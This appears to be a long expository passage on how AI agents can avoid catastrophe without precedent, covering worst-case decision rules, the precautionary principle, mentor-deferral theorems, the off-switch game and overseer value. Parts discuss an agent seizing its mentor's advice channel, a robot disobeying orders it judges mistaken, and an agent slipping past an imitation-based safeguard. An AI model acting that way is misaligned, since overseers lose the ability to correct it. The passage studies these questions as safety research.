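| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent therefore plans to always say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the agent now looks only at what can still happen, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent has lost its reason to keep to the plan.

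The remedy is to remember what each world would have paid if the coin had landed tails. Weighted by the probability of tails, that is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The agent scores an answer in each world by

(probability of what it saw × expected reward from here) + expected reward from what did not happen.

Saying "heads" scores 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" scores 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are again 0.25 and 0.5, so the agent keeps to its plan. The first term also accounts for evidence. If one prior gave an observation a probability of 50 per cent and another gave it 1 per cent, the second prior's predictions now count much less. With only one prior in the set, the method gives the same answers as Bayes' rule.

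An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold several such hypotheses and give them ordinary probabilities. This recreates a version of the dogmatic prior. If each hypothesis allows total loss unless the agent follows one particular plan, the agent follows the plan whose hypothesis is most probable.

### A bandit with a trapped arm

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is also a trap that occasionally costs the agent 1,000. The reported losses imply runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 on each pull of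 the trapped arm.

The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm gave more reward, but none for whether the world was safe or risky. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that started with a definite probability of a risky world.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
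| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with the right prior. Its few catastrophes presumably happened while it was learning which arm gave more reward. When most worlds were safe, it got less than half the reward it could have had. It pulled the worse arm for almost the whole run because it couldn't learn that the other arm was harmless without pulling it.

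A Bayesian could have avoided the trap without a good prior. Once the agent knows which arm pays more, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10p per pull, where p is the probability that the world is risky. The other arm is worth 0.3, so a Bayesian avoids the trap whenever p is above 4 per cent. A Bayesian that started with p at 10 per cent would have been almost as wrong about these worlds as one that started at 1 per cent, but it would have behaved much like the infra-Bayesian agent.

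The setting is also very small. It has two arms and two kinds of world, and the trap is not permanent because the agent plays on after a catastrophe. Most importantly, the agent doesn't know whether the better arm is trapped, but its designers have included that possibility among its hypotheses and told it to worry about it. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their method has not yet been extended to large sets of hypotheses or to problems that take several steps.

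In another test, the chance of a reward could change at every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had given more reward a thousand times in a row, because an adversary might have been luring it in. An agent that reasons from the worst case can learn from experience only if its hypotheses link past outcomes to future ones.

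### The precautionary principle

Governments use a version of worst-case reasoning called the precautionary principle. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and now appears in many international agreements. Under the mild form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. People disagree about rules that demand more than this, but hardly anyone disputes the mild form, since people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire.

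- Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, states a strong version in order to attack it. If an activity might harm health, safety or the environment, regulate it, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.
- The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a restricted version in 2006, adapting conditions from John Rawls. Choose the option with the best worst case if there are no reliable probabilities, if you care little about what you could gain by taking the chance, and if the other options could end in a way you can't accept.
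- The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, proposes a template. If a threat meets a stated standard of evidence and a stated level of harm, take a stated precaution, provided that the same standards don't also rule out the precaution. If several precautions pass, prefer the cheapest.
- Sunstein later defended a limited use of maximin himself. Follow it when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, when neither offers hugely greater gains, and when following it doesn't cost a great deal.

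Gardiner's rule is the closest to maximin over a set of priors. He illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you receive 100 dollars or get shot. In the second, you receive 50 dollars or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is clearly the sensible choice.

### Whether the rule forbids everything

Sunstein argues that the strong version is paralysing. The argument has three premises:

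1. The rule forbids any option that might do serious harm.
2. Holding back is also an option.
3. Every option might do serious harm.

It follows that the rule forbids everything, including doing nothing.

The strong rule does forbid options in this way, but maximin does not. Maximin ranks the options by their worst cases, so it always permits at least one. But if every option could conceivably end in human extinction, all the worst cases are equal and maximin cannot help choose between them.

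Some philosophers have tried to exempt holding back from the worst-case rule because they think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel replies that this doesn't help a regulator, because a government that bans a chemical causes any harm that results from the ban. An artificial agent is in the same position, because it has to choose an action at every step and waiting is one of the actions it can choose.

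In some cases every option might do serious harm, and Sunstein gives many examples. Strict testing keeps out bad drugs but delays good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost of removing arsenic from public water would drive people to private wells containing even more arsenic. In 1930 the strong rule would have forbidden both CFCs and the poisonous refrigerants they replaced.

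In other cases there is a safe alternative. The reactor can stay at 80 degrees, where it has run without trouble, and nobody has to make a mirror bacterium. The strong rule gives a clear answer in both cases, because holding back leaves things much as they were.

Holding back does not always keep an agent out of unprecedented situations. The air already contains more carbon dioxide than at any time in the history of our species. A government that refuses to put reflective particles into the stratosphere avoids one unprecedented situation, but the warming may take it into another. Likewise, refusing an untested vaccine against a new virus avoids one unknown but may leave people exposed to another. In such cases the strong rule forbids both courses, so the paralysis objection succeeds.

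### Three ways to narrow the rule

One reply is to consider only catastrophic outcomes. This excludes many of Sunstein's examples, since a delayed drug or a contaminated well is a serious harm but not a catastrophe. It doesn't settle the choice between nuclear power and coal, because people fear a catastrophe from each.

Gardiner narrows the rule further by requiring that the precaution sacrifice little. Steel objects that this makes the choice too easy. Many rules that give different answers in other cases all recommend averting a catastrophe when this means giving up almost nothing, so such cases don't show which rule to follow when the sacrifice is large. Sunstein adds that the sacrifice is rarely so small in real cases. Eliminating the worst cases of climate change, pandemics or artificial intelligence would mean giving up a great deal.

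Even a rule limited to catastrophes needs some way to dismiss far-fetched ones. Someone could object that banning mirror bacteria might also lead to catastrophe, because research on them would have produced the only cure for some future plague. Nobody can prove this false. The natural answer is that this scenario is much less plausible than the danger from the bacteria, but that answer is a judgement about probability.

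A second reply makes that judgement explicit by requiring a plausible mechanism. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a rule that would phase out or significantly restrict an activity if it could cause a catastrophe in a scientifically plausible way. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. Even Sunstein's strong version has a low threshold of this kind to avoid absurdity.

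Dismissing an outcome as unrealistic is a problem for rules meant for cases without probabilities because, as Sunstein points out, it assigns the outcome a probability, if only a rough one. He suggests that Gardiner must mean that we sometimes know a danger is trivially unlikely even when we can't put numbers on the others. That is reasonable for a well-understood danger, but much harder to justify for a situation with no precedent. Requiring a known mechanism of harm would also have meant accepting CFCs in 1930, when no one knew how they could damage the ozone layer.

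A fixed threshold does not prevent paralysis either. Steel notes that the possible harm from a precaution can pass the same threshold, and the rule then recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it.

The third reply is to keep precautions in proportion to the threat. The European Commission took this approach in 2000, when it asked regulators to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Sunstein shows that some of this weighing is possible without probabilities. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Under maximin, we choose the first, which improves the worst outcome by 1 but lowers the best by 5. That is sensible if the last unit is a matter of life and death, but otherwise it probably isn't.

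A rival rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. If both options do well in the same circumstances, the first could fall short by 5 and the second by only 1, so minimax regret picks the second. Both rules avoid probabilities, but they depend on which outcomes are listed. If someone adds extinction to the second option's possible outcomes, both rules reject that option, however unlikely extinction is.

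Steel's template gives the most precise account of proportion. Suppose a regulator bans anything for which there is some scientific evidence of a catastrophe. Nuclear power meets that standard because of accidents, but banning it would increase the use of coal, which meets the same standard because of global warming. The rule therefore also rules out the ban on nuclear power. If the regulator requires strong evidence instead, and only the evidence against coal is strong enough, the rule allows restricting coal even if nuclear power replaces it. This avoids paralysis, but the regulator has to grade the evidence for each danger.

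Regulators can assess coal and nuclear power using decades of records, but for a mirror bacterium they have only the theoretical argument. Two regulators who follow Steel's template exactly could still reach opposite decisions if only one is convinced that immune systems would fail to stop the bacterium.

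## Deferring to a mentor who knows which actions are safe

An agent doesn't have to weigh the evidence about a danger if it can leave the decision to a mentor who already knows which actions are safe. The pessimistic agents described earlier had mentors, but their own caution kept them away from untried actions. Other agents rely mainly on what the mentor knows. Theorists have proved that such an agent can avoid traps and earn a good reward while asking for help less and less often.

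### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent that at each step either acts or lets a mentor act and observes what the mentor does. She argues that for any task a person can do, people already know enough to avoid the traps, but this knowledge is difficult to pass on because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down as formal rules. She therefore lets the agent defer to the mentor.

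Her theorem assumes that in every state the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that it takes one of the best long-run actions with a probability above some number ε. The second assumption is weak, since someone who pulls arms at random on a slot machine with ten arms and no traps satisfies it for any ε below 0.1. An agent that handed every decision to such a mentor would do no better than random play, so it has to learn from the mentor and then outperform it.

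The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true, and considers them all equally likely. Each hypothesis describes how the world might work and how the mentor might behave in it. The agent then repeats the following steps.

1. At the start of each stretch of time, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and plans to do whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true.
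2. Before each action, it goes through all the hypotheses it still holds. If the mentor would never take that action under one of them, the agent hands over.
3. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using what happened and, after a hand-over, what the mentor chose.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The check in step 2 protects the agent because the mentor never enters a trap, so any action the mentor might take is safe.

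Suppose the agent at the reactor has two hypotheses left, each at 50 per cent. In one, heating the mixture further is the best action, and the mentor does it a fifth of the time. In the other, heating bursts the vessel, and the mentor never does it. Whenever the agent wants to heat the mixture, it hands control to the mentor. If the mentor then heats it, the agent knows that heating is safe and can do it every time from then on, more often than the mentor does. If the mentor does something else, the agent thinks heating is slightly more likely to be dangerous. After 21 hand-overs without any heating, the probability that heating is safe drops below 1 per cent, and an agent with η at 1 per cent stops considering that possibility.

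The hand-overs run out because the agent learns something from each one. It hands over only when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, or when no action is acceptable under all of them, so the mentor's choice is always informative. An agent with N hypotheses has a limited amount to learn, which information theory measures as ln N. As long as it keeps the true hypothesis, the expected number of hand-overs is at most

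ln N / (η × ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1))).

With ten hypotheses, ε at 0.1 and η at 1 per cent, the limit is about 6,100 hand-overs, however long the agent runs. But the agent may discard the true hypothesis by bad luck, and then the check no longer protects the agent. The chance of this is at most η(N − 1), or 9 per cent here. Lowering η to 0.1 per cent reduces that upper bound to 0.9 per cent but raises the limit to about 61,000 hand-overs.

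Kosoy also bounds the agent's regret compared with the best possible policy. The bound depends on H = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. As H grows, the average regret per step shrinks like H^(−1/4), and the number of hand-overs grows like H^(1/4). When H is one million, these factors are about 0.03 and 32, but both must be multiplied by constants, which can be large. With ten hypotheses, three possible actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound doesn't rule out any level of regret until H exceeds about 30 million. With 100 hypotheses, H must exceed about 60 trillion. Both thresholds assume that the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and that recoverable mistakes add no regret.

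The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. A list of 100 hypotheses is very short for describing how a chemical reactor might behave, let alone the world outside it. If the true hypothesis is not on the list, the agent has no protection.

### A mentor who hardly ever makes a fatal mistake

The check in step 2 tests only whether the mentor might take an action, not how often. Suppose that in a certain state the mentor has a one-in-a-billion chance of opening a valve that destroys the reactor. A mentor who faced this decision once a second would make the mistake about once in 32 years. But because the probability is not zero, the action can pass the check, and an agent that has drawn a mistaken hypothesis may open the valve the first time it reaches that state. Kosoy acknowledges that in this case her theorem puts no limit on the agent's chance of entering the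 trap.

She says that the theorem extends easily to a mentor who takes unsafe actions with some small probability δ, as long as δ is much smaller than ε. An agent can then ignore actions that the mentor takes only very rarely. But the designer has to know both numbers to get the best bound, and could hardly estimate δ from a record of the mentor's decisions. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that δ is below one in a billion would take three billion decisions without a fatal mistake.

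The agent can also make the mentor unreliable, for example by seizing the channel that carries the advice. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) calls a state "corrupt" when both the advice and the reward have become unreliable. She proved a version of the theorem that covers corrupt states, assuming that a mentor in an uncorrupted state never takes an action that could lead to a corrupt one. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2019), the protection from traps also covers harmful changes that the agent might make to itself.

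Kosoy calls her assumptions about the mentor "still unrealistic for humans in the real world" because they require a mentor who can already avoid every catastrophe. Such a mentor wouldn't need an agent to prevent disasters. MIRI mentions a later variant with weaker assumptions, in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that its mentor couldn't alone.

### Why a perfectly safe mentor may not be enough

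When there are infinitely many states, an agent can't ask the mentor about every one, as it eventually could with a finite number, so it has to apply the mentor's advice to states similar to the ones it asked about. It can then rely on local generalization, which, as described earlier, limits the risk of reusing advice from a nearby state.

That limit alone doesn't keep the agent safe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues showed that an agent must in general either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Their proof works by adding up many tiny risks.

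Suppose the states are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one, and the mentor always knows which is which. The risky action is harmless at the edges of a section and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which averages to 1 in 40,000 across the section. This satisfies local generalization with L equal to 1, but knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next.

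Suppose the agent runs for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain a mystery, and in those it guesses wrong about half the time, or roughly 450,000 times in all. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about

e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25),

or 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have survived with certainty. Asking more questions doesn't help in general, because a world with more sections can defeat any agent that asks on a shrinking share of its steps.

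The agent therefore also needs the mentor's behaviour to follow a fairly simple rule. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension of a class of rules. For rules that choose between two actions, it is the largest number of states at which the class can produce every possible pattern of choices. "Heat below a certain temperature and cool above it" describes a class with dimension 1, because no such rule cools at 70 degrees and heats at 75. The mentors in the example come from a class with dimension 10,000, because the choice for each section is separate. If the dimension is finite and stays fixed as the agent runs longer, the agent can learn the rule from a limited number of examples.

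### From predicting the mentor to earning a reward

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which Plaut and colleagues published in a journal in 2026, turns this into a theorem about reward. There are infinitely many states, some actions are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. It never sees its rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret over T steps is the reward the mentor would earn from the same starting point minus the reward the agent earns. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven therefore has regret close to T.

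Plaut and colleagues build the proof from three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. They start with a student who predicts the mentor's choice at every step, is told the right answer each time, and can do no lasting harm. If the next state is always somewhat random, known algorithms make only about d × ln T wrong predictions in T steps, where d is the VC dimension. If an adversary can choose the states exactly, the theorem requires a stricter measure of simplicity, called Littlestone dimension.

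1. **Asking only some of the time.** The agent asks at randomly chosen steps, k of them on average, and runs the student's algorithm on those steps alone. The number of wrong predictions grows by a factor of about T/k.
2. **Making every mistake a small one.** Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for the nearest earlier state in which it asked and the mentor took the predicted action. If that state is more than a distance r away, the agent asks again and does what the mentor says. By local generalization, a wrong action that gets past this check adds at most L × r to the chance of catastrophe. The total added chance is therefore at most L × r times the number of wrong predictions.
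3. **Counting reward as well as safety.** The algorithm stays the same. The agent can lose reward by acting worse than the mentor would in its place, or by ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached. The safety guarantee from the second reduction holds for every way of defining catastrophe that fits local generalization, and a suitable definition turns it into a limit on the chance of ending up in worse states. Doing so can cost up to T steps of reward, so the regret from this source is at most T times the total added chance of catastrophe.

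Putting these together, and leaving out the logarithm, gives a regret of about

T × L × r × (T/k) × d.

Asking more often (a larger k) or requiring closer similarity (a smaller r) lowers the regret but means more questions. If n numbers describe a state, a good balance is r = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Regret and the number of questions then both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to constant factors. The exponent is below 1, so as T grows, the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both shrink to zero.

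They shrink very slowly when n is large. For a state with ten numbers the exponent is 21/22, and over a million steps

1,000,000^(21/22) ≈ 534,000.

The agent therefore asks the mentor at random on 53 per cent of its steps, and also whenever a state looks unfamiliar. If a single number described each state, the random share would be about 3 per cent, and with two numbers it would be 10 per cent. With ten numbers, the agent would have to run for 10²² steps to bring the share down to 10 per cent.

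The guarantee on reward takes even longer to become informative. At a million steps, the full regret bound is 534,000 × L × d × ln T, up to a hidden constant. If L, d and that constant are all 1, the bound is about 7.4 million, although an agent can't lose more than a million units of reward in that time. The bound drops below the largest possible loss only after about 10⁴⁴ steps.

Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. This is due more to the size of the space than to the danger in it. Covering a ten-dimensional space with small regions takes an enormous number of them, and the agent needs advice in each region it visits. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko got the same exponent in 2012 for agents that can always recover from their mistakes. Starting with recorded decisions by the mentor could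 considerably reduce the number of questions the agent needs to ask.

The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly, observe everything relevant about each state, and know in advance which class of rules the mentor's rule belongs to. However, it needs no prior over worlds. Kosoy's agent needs one, but it can approach the best possible reward with a mediocre mentor. The theorem of Plaut and colleagues guarantees only that the agent will nearly match the mentor.

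### What the theorems assume about mentors

The table also includes the two mentored pessimistic agents described earlier. A trap or catastrophe here means whichever disaster the theorem is supposed to prevent.

| Theorem | Safe actions | Availability | Knowledge of the current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, traps | Mentor never enters a trap, and takes a best action with probability above ε | Every step | Complete |
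| Kosoy, corrupt states | Mentor never enters a trap or a corrupt state from an uncorrupted one, and sometimes takes a nearly optimal action | Every step, but reliable only in uncorrupted states | Enough to stay safe in every uncorrupted state |
| Plaut and colleagues | No requirement, but the agent is only about as safe as the mentor | Every step | Complete |
| Cohen and Hutter | Mentor must not cause the catastrophe, because the agent leaves the first occurrence to it | Every step | The history so far |
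| Ebtekar and Cohen | None of the mentors may cause the catastrophe | Every step | The history so far |

All of these theorems assume a mentor who is always available and answers promptly. Plaut and colleagues would like to extend their work to agents without a mentor, which might learn from experiences that are bad but not fatal, as someone who has had serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards.

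The last column matters more than it may seem. If the reactor's wall thickness is part of the state, a mentor with complete knowledge can give one answer for a sound wall and another for a corroded one, but an engineer who sees only the temperature gives the same answer for both. She might approve a batch that bursts the vessel, and so fail Kosoy's first condition, even if she is careful.

The entry "no requirement" also doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent that destroys the reactor has no regret if its mentor would have destroyed it too. Plaut and colleagues therefore say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no such mentor is available.

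Kosoy requires a mentor who is safe in the true world. She has also considered a weaker standard, under which the mentor only has to act sensibly given their beliefs. The agent would then do about as well as possible, judged by those beliefs. If the mentor wrongly believed that 81 degrees was harmless, the agent could run the batch and still satisfy the theorem.

Under the stricter standard, the mentor has to be right about every state, including a batch at 81 degrees that no one has ever run. A mentor who meets that standard already has a safe and roughly correct danger prior. Each of these theorems requires the mentor, instead of the agent, to have the danger prior, and none explains how the mentor got it.

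## Deferring to overseers who have no precedent either

An agent about to run a reaction that no laboratory has run has no mentor who knows which actions are safe. It may still have an overseer, a person or institution that can approve, veto or correct what it does. But the overseer has never seen the reaction either, and a simple argument suggests that asking her is pointless:

1. Deferring to an overseer helps only if she knows something the agent doesn't.
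2. Knowledge of danger comes from experience.
3. Nobody has experience of an unprecedented situation.

If all three premises are true, deference can't help in an unprecedented situation.

The second premise is too strong. Molina and Rowland worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone before anyone had observed it, and the Los Alamos physicists calculated a limit on how readily the air could burn. Both groups used theories based on experience with other things.

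The third premise depends on how broadly a situation is defined. Nobody had seen what diclofenac does to vultures, but Indian farmers and pharmacologists together knew enough to ask for a test.

A capable agent may already know all of this, though, since it can read the same textbooks as the overseer and do the same calculations faster. So the argument depends on the first premise and on what the overseer could know that the agent doesn't.

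### What an overseer's answer is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot does better by letting a person switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but doesn't know the value of its plan to her, U. It can carry out the plan at once, which gives U, or switch itself off, which gives 0. It can also tell her the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

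If the overseer always judges correctly, asking her first is never worse than acting alone, because she stops exactly the plans for which U is below zero. Suppose a plan gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 5 with probability 0.1. Acting alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. Asking first has an expected value of 0.9, because she stops the plan whenever it would lose 5.

Now suppose she judges either kind of plan correctly with probability q. She lets a good plan through with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so asking is worth

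0.9 × q × 1 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 5 = 1.4q − 0.5.

Asking is worth more than the 0.4 the agent would get alone only if q is above about 0.64. If the overseer decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in general, asking is never better than the best the agent can do by itself if the overseer's choice doesn't depend on the plan's value. For example, they say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

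They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from asking = σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here c is the chance that the overseer overrules the robot's best guess, and s is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the plan's value. If she decides by tossing a coin, s is 0 and c is 1/2, so the robot loses half of |μ| by asking, as in the example. So the first premise is correct within this game.

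But the threshold of 64 per cent applies only to an overseer who judges good and bad plans equally well. More generally, whether she is worth asking depends on how much more likely she is to veto a bad plan than a good one. In the example, vetoing all the bad plans would save 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and vetoing all the good ones would lose 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Asking is therefore worthwhile if she is more than 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to veto a bad plan as a good one. Even an overseer who knows very little about the danger and catches only one bad plan in ten is worth asking if she blocks fewer than one good plan in 18.

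When the possible loss is large enough, the agent should compare asking with doing nothing. If the bad outcome is a loss of 1,000 instead of 5, acting alone is worth about −99, so an agent that can't ask should drop the plan. Asking is worth 100.9q − 100, where q is the chance that the overseer is right, so it beats doing nothing only if q is above 99.1 per cent. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, asking is worth about −9, because she sometimes approves harmful plans that the agent would otherwise have dropped.

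The 0.9 and 0.1 in these examples come from the agent's own danger prior. If it put the chance of losing 5 at 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, acting alone would be worth 0.994, and asking would be better only if q were above 99.5 per cent. If the hazard is not on the agent's list, the agent has no reason to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that first has to learn the person's preferences. If she is not perfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what she wants.

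An agent that defers to overseers also needs a roughly correct danger prior, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

### When obedience costs value

An overseer with no precedent to rely on will make mistakes, and an obedient agent will act on them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how much worse this makes the outcome. In its model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that doesn't help her get it. The robot infers her preferences from her orders and then chooses its own action.

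They prove that the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better unless the person never makes a mistake. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it eventually follows only the right orders. The worse the person's orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by overruling her, but it also learns more slowly because her orders reveal less about what she wants.

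The proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the overseer cares about, so it is a weaker reason than it seems to ignore one who is out of her depth. In simulations, Milli and colleagues described each action by ten features, much as a car might be described by its speed and cost, and then left some of them out of the robot's model. The robot disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful. The robot became more obedient and still did better than a blindly obedient one. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err towards obedience.

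They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot follows the first ten orders whatever it thinks of them, and checks whether each order would be the best choice under some set of preferences its model allows. If orders often fail this check, the model probably lacks a feature, and the robot keeps obeying.

A missing feature is much like a hazard missing from the agent's list, but the check can reveal the hazard only if the overseer knows about it and gives orders that depend on it. A robot working for Thomas Midgley in 1930 would have found nothing odd in his orders, because he knew no more about the ozone layer than it did.

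### What an uninformed overseer can still add

An overseer may be just as ignorant as the agent but make different mistakes. The agent proposes only plans that have passed its own checks, so the dangerous plans that reach her are the ones it failed to recognize as dangerous. Suppose the agent considers 1,000 dangerous plans and rejects 900. An overseer who would catch half of the 1,000 stops about 50 of the remaining 100 if her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If the plans she would catch are all among the 900, she stops none. An overseer who knows less but has a different background may therefore stop more dangerous plans than an expert who thinks like the agent.

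The overseer also knows what people want. In the off-switch game, the robot is unsure how much its plan is worth to her, so it makes sense to ask her. Suppose an agent predicts that putting reflective particles into the stratosphere would make the sky whiter. Nobody has lived under such a sky, but people can judge, imperfectly, how much they would mind, and they can do it better than the agent can. Knowing what people want helps only with consequences that someone has predicted. It makes the overseer no more likely than the agent to foresee, for example, that a by-product will dissolve the reactor's seals.

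Some overseers, unlike the agent, have a right to decide. If a plan puts everyone at risk, people can reasonably insist that someone answerable to them approve it, even if that person's forecast is no better than the agent's. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the power to override them. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) judge these provisions ill-suited to agents designed to work largely without people. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The right to decide does not raise q, so an overseer who has it can still approve a disastrous plan.

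Asking also takes time, and someone may discover the danger in the meantime. In the example, the bad outcome contributes an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If a month's delay has a one in five chance of exposing a bad plan, it saves 0.1 on average, so it is worthwhile if the loss from waiting is smaller than that. The overseer herself needn't know anything, but someone has to be looking for the danger, and it has to be detectable without carrying out the plan. A month would have been far too short to expose the danger of CFCs.

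### Checking a result that nobody had found

People can often check an answer they could not have found. No ordinary computer can find the two large prime numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number, but a laptop can multiply them to confirm the answer. Similarly, an overseer who could never have designed a plan may be able to check it.

Cryptographers had to do something like this in November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced new results about lattice cryptography. It relies on mathematical problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to protect data against future quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Anthropic's Claude model found the results. One of the four papers describes a quantum attack on the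 standards, and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

A computer checked every step of the proofs, which are written in the formal language Lean, so nobody had to trust Claude or retrace its reasoning to know that the theorems are true. But people still have to confirm that each theorem in Lean means the same as the claim in the paper. The formal proofs also don't cover every published claim, according to Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

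The theorems also did not establish whether anyone's data was in danger. Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November (Otto 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, published its assessment on 30 November, the day the papers came out.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the standards build their lattices from several components, each of size n. As n grows, the computation needed for the new attack increases much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security. At n = 256, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need much less computation and are already far from feasible.

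The panel advised people to continue moving to the new standards, to use the highest security level each application can support, and to build systems that can quickly switch encryption schemes. It expected researchers to improve the attack soon but did not say whether the improvements would make it practical.

This is good evidence that, within two weeks, experts can assess a result they did not find themselves. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because a computer could check the theorems and cryptographers had long experience of estimating the resources attacks need. If the panel's assessment turns out to be too optimistic, people can still change the standards, but they cannot recover data that someone has already collected and decrypted. The panel also used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the resources it needs, so the assessment was not entirely independent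 of AI.

Most questions about danger are harder to check. A computer could verify the earlier calculation of the reactor's heating and cooling, but this would rule out only algebra mistakes. The formulas could still omit a hazard. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation in flawed safety arguments. Proof checkers catch the calculation errors, but people have to find the other two kinds.

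An overseer can also refuse any plan she doesn't understand until the agent has explained it in steps she can check. Someone who knows nothing about nuclear reactors can sensibly decline to build one. But the agent then has to give up any plan whose safety it can't explain to her, including some that are safe.

### Imitating a careful person

Overseers are slow and often unavailable, so designers may instead train a model to imitate a trustworthy person, then keep the agent's behaviour close to the model's. This safeguard is unreliable in new situations, and Cohen and colleagues worked out how little protection it gives.

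The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the agent is certain to do something that the imitator would do with probability p, the divergence is ln(1/p). A limit of 10 therefore allows any behaviour that the imitator would produce with a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000.

An agent can stay close to the imitator and still be far from the person. Suppose the person would never open a certain valve, but the imitator has too little data to rule this out and assigns it a 1 per cent probability. An agent that opens the valve 1 per cent of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because her probability of opening it is zero.

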